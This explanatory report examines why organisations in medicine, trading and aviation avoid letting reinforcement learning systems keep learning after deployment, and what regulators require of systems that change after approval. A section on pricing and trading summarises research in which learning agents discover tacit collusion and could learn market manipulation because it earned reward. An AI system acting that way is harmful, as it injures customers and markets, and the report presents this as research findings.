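Some medical studies do use live learning, and the best-known ones send messages to people's phones. HeartSteps, a series of physical activity studies, used an algorithm that decided several times a day whether to suggest a short walk and learned from how many steps participants then took. Oralytics does something similar for toothbrushing. Participants at risk of dental disease receive an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the algorithm decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a message. The message might offer feedback on earlier brushing or a chance to win a gift for a charity, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022).

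Oralytics explores by Thompson sampling. The algorithm estimates how much a message helps and how uncertain that estimate is, then acts on a random draw from the resulting distribution, so it explores less as the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose it estimates that a message adds ten seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of ten seconds. About 84% of its draws will be above zero, so it will send a message about 84% of the time. If more data reduces the standard deviation to three seconds and the estimate stays the same, it will send one almost every time.

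The designers of such a trial usually keep some randomness in the algorithm's choices throughout. If they hold the chance of a message between 20% and 80%, participants will continue to have some brushing sessions with a message and some without, which researchers can compare at the end. This design also avoids most of the problems that spoiled the sepsis studies. The algorithm records the exact probability of each choice, so researchers don't have to guess it, and a random draw cannot depend on an unrecorded symptom. Because each choice has at least a 20% probability, no single decision can have an importance weight above five.

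Oralytics began cautiously. Its designers used data from an earlier study of 32 people, who brushed for 28 days without receiving any messages, as a starting point for the algorithm. In the spring of 2023 they ran a pilot with ten participants before the main trial, in which 70 people each took part for 70 days, or 140 decisions. They recruited the 70 in groups of about five every two weeks, so a serious fault in the first weeks would have reached only a handful of people.

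*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the automatic monitoring system built for the trial. Such monitoring has to catch ordinary software failures as well as bad learning. A toothbrush may fail to upload its data, or an update may crash overnight. The app then needs a fallback chosen beforehand, such as the last working policy or a fixed schedule of messages, so that a crash doesn't flood participants with messages or leave gaps that ruin the data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that, after the trial, the team also checked its design decisions by replaying the data through resampled versions of the study.

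Google has tried the approach on a much larger scale. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in a trial called PEARL. One group received no extra messages. The other three got one a day, chosen at random, by a fixed rule based on a questionnaire, or by a reinforcement learning algorithm that picked among six themes and two times of day. Every week during the trial, the team retrained the algorithm on all the results so far and checked the new version against data kept out of training before deploying it.

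After one month, people in the learning group walked 218 more steps a day than those who got random messages. The researchers had chosen the two-month results in advance as their main comparison. By then, the learning group still walked 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages, but no longer clearly more than those who got random or fixed ones. The main analysis covered only 7,711 of the people enrolled. PEARL shows that an algorithm can learn from thousands of people at once without obvious trouble, but it is weaker evidence that the learning was worth the effort.

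These trials avoid most of the obstacles to exploration in deployed systems, for three reasons that do not apply to treatment with vasopressin. A badly chosen message is a small nuisance that a participant can dismiss. The result arrives within a day, so a mistake cannot affect months of patients before anyone notices. And one unhelpful reminder does not change what the algorithm can do the next day.

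### How fast a trial should adapt

Long before they had reinforcement learning, doctors thought of adapting trials to the results so far. In an ordinary randomised trial, the chance of getting each treatment stays the same throughout. Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the chances towards the treatment that is doing better, so that fewer patients get the worse one. This involves the same trade-off as the braking controller, between using current knowledge and learning more.

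A Michigan trial published in 1985 shows what can happen when a trial shifts patients too quickly towards the treatment that seems better. It tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborn babies whose lungs were failing. The doctors used a scheme called "randomised play-the-winner", which chooses each baby's treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. When a baby survives, the doctors add a ball for the treatment that baby had, and when a baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

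The first baby received ECMO and survived, which made the balls two for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The second was assigned conventional treatment and died, which made them three to one. The next ten babies all received ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and none out of one on conventional treatment.

The scheme worked very well for those 12 babies, but its evidence for ECMO depended on a single baby in the comparison group. If ECMO had made no difference and one of the 12 was going to die anyway, there was a one in 12 chance that it would be the baby on conventional treatment. Many doctors found this evidence unconvincing.

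An ordinary trial with six babies in each group might have settled the matter. If all six on ECMO had survived and five of the other six had died, the chance of all five deaths falling in the conventional group by luck would have been under 1%. But five babies would have died instead of one. The 1985 trial avoided those extra deaths partly by postponing them to later trials, because doubts about the evidence for ECMO lasted another decade. In a British trial published in 1996, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional treatment died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO.

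Trials can adapt without going to this extreme. They can give the first group of patients equal odds of each treatment before shifting those odds, or guarantee each treatment a minimum share of patients, as the limits on message probabilities do in phone studies. Either method gives up some immediate benefit to patients to get an answer that other doctors will believe.

### Does medicine forbid exploration?

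Medicine has accepted some exploration on patients for decades, under conditions that limit who is exposed to it and for how long. In the ECMO trials and VASSPR, for example, researchers gave patients different treatments to find out which was better. Jeter and colleagues call learning by trial and error on real patients "patently unethical". Taken literally, that would rule out these trials.

Trial participants, or someone acting for them, normally give informed consent, with special rules for emergencies. Experts must also be uncertain which treatment is better, so that nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse one. Both of VASSPR's thresholds fall within current practice in American hospitals, and a doctor who thinks the assigned threshold is wrong for a patient can depart from it. An algorithm that explored by choosing randomly among 25 dose combinations would sometimes give no vasopressor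 to a patient in deep shock, which doctors agree is the wrong treatment.

Larger trials also have stopping rules. A committee independent of the researchers reviews the results at set points and can end the trial if one treatment is clearly better or is doing harm. This limits the total risk, whereas the risk from an algorithm that keeps exploring for as long as it is in service has no such limit.

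Live learning in ordinary care would usually lack all of this. Patients come for treatment, not to take part in a study, and the exploration has no planned end. Hospitals could in principle supply the missing conditions by running a learning algorithm as a permanent trial, with consent and a committee. Researchers already do something close to this with phone messages. Learning to treat sepsis this way would be slow, because ten decisions with 25 options each allow about 100 trillion courses of treatment, and a trial can compare only a few.

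Offline learning therefore searches patient records for a promising treatment policy, and a trial compares that policy with usual care. The policy has to stay fixed during the trial so that the result applies to a specific version. If that version does better than usual care, hospitals can adopt it and use new records to find the next one. Regulators have begun to write rules for medical software that changes in steps like this. The trial is the slow step, and nearly eight years after the AI Clinician appeared, sepsis researchers have many learned policies but still no large randomised trial of one.

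## Learning algorithms and trading limits in finance

Trading has few of the obstacles that slow down learning in medicine. A bank finds out within hours how well it carried out an order, and it may carry out thousands of orders a week. A bad order loses money but doesn't endanger anyone's life, and a firm can change a program's parameters between orders. Yet none of the firms described below clearly uses live learning, though they do update their models, some of them regularly. This suggests that physical danger and slow feedback are not the only reasons to avoid it.

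### Price prediction at Dutch trading firms

In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, investigated how four major proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, used machine learning. It reported in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine learning component. The models predicted prices, often from hundreds of measurements of recent orders. If a model predicted a rise, code written by a programmer sent the buy order.

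The regulator found no reinforcement learning at these firms, although most of them thought it might become useful. It warned that the sample did not represent high-speed trading as a whole and expected that other traders were already using the method. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), a later survey of 323 institutions, found that proprietary traders use AI to forecast prices and optimise trading strategies. Optimising strategies could involve reinforcement learning or much older techniques.

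Price prediction gives a firm most of the benefits of fast feedback without exploration, because the firm can see a share's price one second later whether or not it bought any. In an eight-hour session, it can check 28,800 one-second predictions for a single share without placing an order. The Dutch firms adapted their systems to the market without live learning. They regularly updated their models' parameters by comparing predictions with prices, rather than using rewards for the system's own actions.

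### LOXM and Aiden

Reinforcement learning is better suited to execution, which means carrying out a large order that a client has already decided to place. A broker who buys a million shares at once pushes the price up, but buying them slowly risks the price rising for other reasons in the meantime. Each purchase affects the price of the next, so the broker needs a policy for the whole sequence.

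JPMorgan introduced a trade execution system called LOXM in Europe and planned to extend it worldwide, according to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017). Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading in Europe, described LOXM's training in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018). His team simulated orders, their execution and their effect on the market, then used the resulting rewards to adjust the system. He said the bank was "moving very cautiously", but did not say whether LOXM also learned from its live trades.

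Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched a similar system, Aiden, in 2020. The bank's public descriptions of Aiden sound more like live learning. It said Aiden could "learn from each of its previous actions", in a release that Markets Media reproduced as *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020). Two years later it said a second version used reinforcement learning "to gain experience in real-time", according to Crowdfund Insider's *RBC Capital Markets Introduces Aiden Arrival, the Second Algorithm on Aiden Platform* (2022).

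A technical article by RBC Borealis, the bank's research institute, suggests another reading. Aiden trains in a simulated market built from historical data, because RBC did not want to put it into a real market before it had learned to trade well. Its inputs include market conditions and its own recent actions, and its network carries a memory from one step to the next. A policy with those inputs can react to what it has just done even if its parameters are fixed. For example, if its last three orders took a long time to find sellers, it may offer a higher price for the fourth.

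RBC also said that Aiden adapted to the sudden market swings of the COVID-19 pandemic. A frozen policy could also do this if its training included volatile markets. The technical article does not make clear whether Aiden's parameters change after deployment, so the bank may be retraining it between releases, updating it live or doing neither. Simulated training is the only part of the process that both banks describe clearly.

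### Why markets are hard to learn from

The gain from using a good execution policy instead of an ordinary one is very small compared with random price movements. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) compared policies on 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion. Relative to the price at the start of the order, a standard schedule that spreads purchases in line with market volume cost 5.23 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the best learned policy cost 2.13. The difference of 3.1 basis points saves about $1,300 on an average order of $4.3 million.

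Suppose that chance typically moves the price by 100 basis points while a bank carries out an order. After 100 orders, the average result would still be off by about 10 basis points, more than three times the saving. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so the saving would be twice as large as the error only after

(2 × 100 / 3.1)² ≈ 4,200 orders

A bank with 200 suitable orders a day would need 21 trading days for this one comparison. A system that changed its policy after every few orders would mostly be responding to random variation in the results. In a simulator, engineers can run two policies through the same day's prices, which removes much of that variation.

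The market may also change during those 21 days. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) describes finance as "more Darwinian than Newtonian" because its participants keep evolving. The resulting distribution shift makes a frozen policy outdated, which is a reason to update policies often. But the last few days provide too little data to separate skill from luck, and data from the last few years partly reflects a market that no longer exists.

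A system's own trades also move the prices it learns from. In an example from RBC Borealis, a trader offers to buy 1,750 shares for at most $166.01 each. Sellers are offering 500 at $166.00 and 250 at $166.01, so the trader buys those and the offer for the remaining 1,000 stays open. The lowest asking price and the highest bid have both risen, although there is no new information about the company. A learning system that values its shares at the latest price would record a profit on the first 500 and might treat the purchase as well timed. If it then bought more, it would push the price up again and record further profits, and the mistake would become apparent only when it tried to sell.

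For this reason, JPMorgan's simulators included the market's response to the system's orders, but Bacoyannis and colleagues admitted that the simulators could not reproduce every property of a real market. The impact model in the 2026 execution study shows how difficult this is. Its developers report that it explained more than 2% of the variation in data it was not trained on, which they count as a success.

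Rivals can also exploit a predictable trader. The AFM points out that many firms use similar inputs, such as the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell, so one firm can guess how another's model will react. In spoofing, which is illegal, a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. A model that predicts prices might respond by raising its forecast.

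A live learner has the further weakness that a rival can train it. Imagine a learner that expects no profit from buying when large buy orders appear. A rival places such orders 20 times and lets the learner make $100 each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected profit rises to

$100 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ $88

Teaching the learner this false lesson costs the rival about $2,000, but the rival profits if the learner then makes a much larger purchase from it at an inflated price. A frozen policy would not learn the false lesson, but it would give rivals more time to find its existing weaknesses. Predictability is therefore a reason to check updates before release, but not to leave a trading policy unchanged for years.

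### What the reward leaves out

A reward based only on average cost suits few clients. Bacoyannis and colleagues replace the average with a "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed result that a client would consider as good as a gamble:

CE = U⁻¹(E[U(R)])

The certainty equivalent of an uncertain result R is U⁻¹(E[U(R)]), where U measures how much the client values each result, E takes the average, and U⁻¹ converts that average back into money. Suppose a trading schedule has an even chance of saving $10,000 or nothing, and the client's U is the square root. The two results have values of 100 and 0, which average 50, so the certainty equivalent is 50² = $2,500. This client would prefer a guaranteed saving of $3,000 to the gamble, even though the gamble saves $5,000 on average.

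A trading system that learns only from profits and losses can learn that an order was too large, but not that spoofing is illegal, because spoofing may be profitable. Designers have to add such prohibitions themselves. The AFM considers it likely that a trading algorithm based on reinforcement learning would learn to manipulate the market if manipulation earned reward and nothing prevented it. It cites a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta in which manipulation emerged as a program's best strategy, although its builder had not intended this. Mizuta's program used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods favor whatever scores well.

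Finance therefore only partly supports the argument drawn from cars and hospitals. Fear of injuring people cannot explain why a bank trains its execution system in a simulator. Some of the reasons above concern harm to clients or to the market, but noise and changing conditions matter mainly because they might make live learning unprofitable. If a trading firm avoids live learning, that is weaker evidence of a judgement about safety than if an airline does.

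### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Its system followed fixed rules and did not learn. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

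In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

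When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

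Many of the unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The firm's positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped them within the first second if they had all gone into that account at a steady pace. Knight instead relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

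Like Waymo's school-bus fault, Knight's failure counts against gated updates, though it isn't evidence that learning systems are dangerous. Knight released its code in stages, but staged release helps only if someone checks each stage. Returning to the earlier version made the problem worse because that version was faulty too. The failure also shows how little time people have to intervene in a fast automated system. A live learner that developed a bad policy at that speed would need the same kind of automatic limit as a frozen policy that had passed its tests.

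### Limits, tests and kill functions

The rule Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, came into force in stages in 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. If a broker has a limit of $50 million and has already used $48 million, its controls should reject a new order for $3 million, whichever program sent it. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

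These limits apply to a learning system regardless of how it works. They cap the damage from a bad policy but do not correct the policy, so a program could still lose money steadily through thousands of small orders that each pass the checks.

European rules also cover how firms test and change their algorithms. Under the regulation RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in and ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". The firm must also have a kill function, which cancels all its open orders at once in an emergency. Its systems must be able to handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months.

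RTS 6 requires a new test after any material change. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes that may count as material. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a system increases its order size by 1% a day, each step is small, but the order size doubles in 70 trading days.

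The guidance does not ban live learning, but it makes continuous change hard to justify. A firm would have to retest constantly or define in advance how far the policy could change before the change counted as material. Setting such a range would suit a system that adjusts two or three numbers better than one that adjusts a large neural network. The Dutch regulator AFM, in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), asks firms to apply a consistent definition of a material change and to keep their algorithms explainable and auditable.

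American banks also have guidance on managing the risks of models in general. In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that independent experts challenge a model and that banks monitor it in use. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it sooner with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance is voluntary and mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

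It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and "agentic" ones as too new. It defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which clearly includes a price predictor but may not include an execution policy that chooses orders. The regulators promised to ask for public comments on AI models "in the near future", according to Davis Polk (2026), a law firm.

### Programs that learn not to compete

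Learning programs can also cause harm when each one works as intended. Suppose two shops set prices by reinforcement learning, and their programs learn that both shops earn more when neither undercuts the other. Customers then pay more, even though nobody has agreed to fix prices. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products, with a simple reinforcement learning program setting each firm's price. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices and received its own profit as the reward. It had access to both firms' prices from the previous round, but could not communicate with the other program and had no instruction to cooperate. The programs explored often at first and less over time.

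The researchers measured the result on a scale:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly, a score of 80% means a profit of $140. The programs typically scored between 70% and 90%. The average was 85% in the main set-up, 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

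High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to about their earlier level. The programs had learned to make undercutting unprofitable by punishing it, which is how economists expect collusion to sustain itself.

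*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulates financial markets in which several learning traders have private information about an asset's value. Other participants trade at random, and prices respond to the total of all orders. When one learning trader buys aggressively, the price reveals the information and all of them profit less. In the simulations, the learning traders came to trade less aggressively, so they earned more than they would have under competition and prices reflected less of what they knew.

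They reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, a trader could infer from the price that another had been too aggressive, and responded by trading aggressively too. When there was a lot, the outcome came from a flaw in how the programs learned. If an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, the program gave it a low rating and seldom tried it again. If an order did well through good luck, the program repeated it and soon corrected the rating. Since luck affects aggressive orders more, all the traders became more cautious. The braking controller that never retries hard braking makes the same kind of mistake, but the traders profit from theirs when they all make it.

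The main objection to these experiments is that the programs need a great deal of practice in a simple, unchanging market. Calvano's programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle in the main set-up. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to play that many rounds. Real sellers also face new competitors, changing costs and far more than 15 possible prices, any of which could prevent a pattern from forming.

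But at one decision a second, 850,000 rounds take less than ten days, so the objection about learning time is weaker for trading than for shops. Firms can also train their algorithms in simulation, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out. RBC Borealis describes training several agents that compete in the same simulated market and learn from one another. Nothing suggests that Aiden colludes, and a policy that had learned to cooperate with copies of itself might not cooperate with another bank's system. But freezing a policy before release would not remove collusive behaviour it had already learned. Limits on individual orders would not catch it either, because every order could have an ordinary size and price.

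## What regulators require of systems that change after approval

A European trading firm that retrains its algorithm may have to test it again before using it, and regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars take a similar approach. None of the rules described below prohibits training a policy with reinforcement learning before release. Only Europe's aviation regulator has openly ruled out learning in service, and it describes this as its position for now. Elsewhere, a policy may change after release if somebody checks the new version, or if the developer has specified in advance what may change and how to test it.

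### Aircraft in the United States

American rules for aircraft systems are broad enough to cover a neural network. They require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The FAA used these rules when software first entered aircraft, and expects them to work for learned systems too. A company that adds AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must have the aircraft certified again.

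Neural networks make it harder to produce the evidence regulators require. Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots below 500 feet. In conventional software, engineers can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500. If they edit that line, they can identify and retest the requirements that depend on it. Nobody can trace the warning to particular weights in a network, and one round of training may change all the weights at once, so engineers have no obvious way to limit retesting to what the change affected.

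The FAA still wants the effort to be in proportion to the revision, but it has not settled how much retesting a small revision needs. It sees frequent updates as an opportunity as well as a burden, because data from systems in service can expose faults quickly.

The FAA suggested in 2024 that systems that learn in flight might need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would resemble the regular proficiency checks that airline pilots take. A pilot's habits change slowly between checks, but the Atari programs that Schaul and colleagues studied changed their preferred action in several percent of situations after a single update. Rechecking such a system every six months would provide little assurance about its behavior between checks unless something also limited how much it could change.

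The FAA has not banned live learning, but it gave the subject a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years. A company that proposed a live-learning autopilot would have to invent a method of proof and then persuade the agency to accept it.

The FAA holds the designer responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and it describes a learned system, whose training ends before deployment, as one under the designer's direct control. If the system kept learning in service, the designer would be responsible for behaviour that nobody had examined.

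Even a small neural network that does not learn in flight has needed special treatment. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact network in place of a slower calculation. The pilot can ignore its advice, and Collins chose it as a trial because an error would do little harm. The company gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

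### Europe's limit on learning in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written general guidance before approving applications. The second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and left reinforcement learning for a later issue.

Aviation engineers assign each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would initially accept supervised machine learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D or below. These limits apply whether or not a model changes after release, so even a frozen network cannot be used for any function whose failure could bring down an airliner.

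EASA also expected developers to control versions so that "only tested and approved models are deployed", and to check recorded data for signs that conditions had changed. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a company that moves an unchanged model to different hardware must analyse which parts of the approval still hold. A policy that updated its own weights during a flight would be very hard to fit into this approval process.

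EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA currently prohibits certified systems from learning while in use. Developers must train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. EASA presents this as a deliberate limit that leaves companies room to innovate.

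The boundary is not yet binding law. Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. For now, EASA uses its Concept Papers to set conditions for individual projects, so a company seeking approval would probably meet the same objection.

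On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the Concept Paper that adds reinforcement learning. The draft also covers "advanced automation", which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. EASA (2026) did not state in its announcement whether a policy could keep learning in flight. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself relax the limit, because a developer can still freeze a policy trained that way before submitting it for approval. EASA's definition of reinforcement learning refers to an environment in which the system can "practise".

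In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed control over a system's configuration among the evidence it wants, and named model updates among the things that can disrupt an AI system's performance. Over two years, European aviation guidance has begun to accept reinforcement learning as a training method, but it has apparently not become more open to live learning.

### Approving medical changes in advance

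In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining counted as such a change, a maker would have to choose between frequent reviews and an outdated model. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan".

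The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each.

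Imagine software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It works well on older scanners but misses too many cases on a new model. The maker's description of changes might cover retraining on images from the new scanner, but not looking for other diseases. The method might set out how doctors will label the images and require each version to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each type of scanner, with a limit on false alarms. In the assessment of effects, the maker might note that learning about the new scanner could damage performance on the old ones, which is why the test scores them separately. Here are invented results for 500 test images of collapsed lungs:

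| Scanner | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older types (300 images) | 276 found (92%) | 255 found (85%) | 279 found (93%) |
| New type (200 images) | 160 found (80%) | 190 found (95%) | 184 found (92%) |
| All | 436 found (87%) | 445 found (89%) | 463 found (93%) |

Version 2 is better than Version 1 overall but worse on the older scanners, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. Version 3 passes, so the maker can release it to hospitals without another FDA review. If the maker later wants the software to find broken ribs as well, it has to make a new submission.

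The FDA's approach can allow live learning. A plan can include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another. The X-ray software could in principle retrain every night, run the agreed test and install any version that passed.

A test designed for occasional updates would be too weak for that schedule. A version that really finds only 88% of collapsed lungs on older scanners would still reach 270 out of 300 by luck about one time in six. If the software produced seven such versions in a week and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 70%. The maker would need a larger test, a stricter threshold or fewer attempts.

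Plans of this kind work better for software that recognises things than for reinforcement learning software that chooses treatments. Whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung doesn't depend on which version of the software examines it, so the maker can test each new version on stored images. Testing a new sepsis policy on old patient records would require off-policy evaluation, which has the same problems here as it did for the AI Clinician, and no pass mark can remove them.

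In 2020, before Congress acted, the FDA authorised heart-ultrasound software with an early plan of this type. It is not clear that the agency has authorised any device that keeps learning from its own patients.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the FDA by setting explicit terms for systems that continue to learn. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to run an electricity grid. The developer must first complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. The developer carries out this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

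The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

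A developer could document that a system for balancing an electricity grid will adjust its seasonal settings every week and keep its forecasting error below 3%. If the error rose to 5%, the system would be outside the documented plan. The developer does not have to predict every new setting but must know the limits the system will stay within as it learns, which may be the hardest thing to know about a large network that explores.

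Article 15(4) of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a lender's system stops approving applicants from one district after three of the first 20 borrowers there default. Even if the true default rate is 5%, the system will get no new repayment data from the district to correct its estimate of 15%.

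One remedy is to keep approving some of the district's applicants at random. After 100 such loans with five defaults, the estimated default rate would fall to about 7%. Random approval is a form of exploration, so a developer trying to comply with Article 15(4) might have to let the system explore more, and the lender would pay for the defaults.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

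Aircraft and cars mostly fall outside this procedure. Instead, the EU must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries, and EASA drew up NPA 2025-07 in response. Those requirements include the article on feedback loops but not the one that exempts planned learning from reassessment. They don't oblige EASA to rule out live learning, so EASA's limit on it reflects the agency's judgement about aviation.

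### Cars in Europe and the United States

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, extends this system to software updates. The maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process of managing updates, and it must record every update. Before each one, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, as a change to automatic steering might, the maker must go back to the authority before installing the update.

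Approved software can carry an identification number, which changes when the maker makes a modification relevant to approval. An inspector can use the number to check that a car contains the right software. If each car's policy learned from its own journeys, thousands of cars with the same number would soon contain different policies. The regulation also treats an update as a package that takes software from one version to the next, but a policy that learns on the road changes without one. The regulation therefore makes no provision for live learning, rather than forbidding it outright.

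The United States has no such approval step. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection rather than how software drives. Waymo can install a new driving policy across its fleet without asking NHTSA, and no federal rule would stop it from letting its cars learn as they drive. The agency can investigate afterwards, and the company must recall the cars if they have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, as happened with the school buses. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

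### Did the rules cause the caution?

Changing the rules to allow live learning would lead companies to adopt it if regulation is the main reason they freeze policies, but would change little if the rules mostly reflect what engineers had already concluded.

Regulators give engineering reasons for these requirements. The FAA's point that nobody can qualify every version of a changing system would apply to a manufacturer even in a country with no aviation authority. Industry also helped develop the European proposal. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and Amazon in the group that worked on it, along with the FAA. This is weak evidence, because a list of members doesn't show who wanted the limit on learning. Established manufacturers can also benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

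Some of the pressure comes from pilots. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Those demands would exclude many neural networks that no longer learn after deployment, as well as systems that do.

The less regulated cases are better evidence of whether approval rules are what prevents live learning. American robotaxis are the best example, since federal law leaves Waymo free to update as it likes and the company still puts every change through a release decision. AlphaGo had no safety regulator, and its developers also stopped its learning before it played. The Dutch trading firms could update their models regularly under the rules they had to follow, but they still did not train on rewards from their own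 trades. If approval rules were the main obstacle, live learning should have appeared in at least some of these cases.

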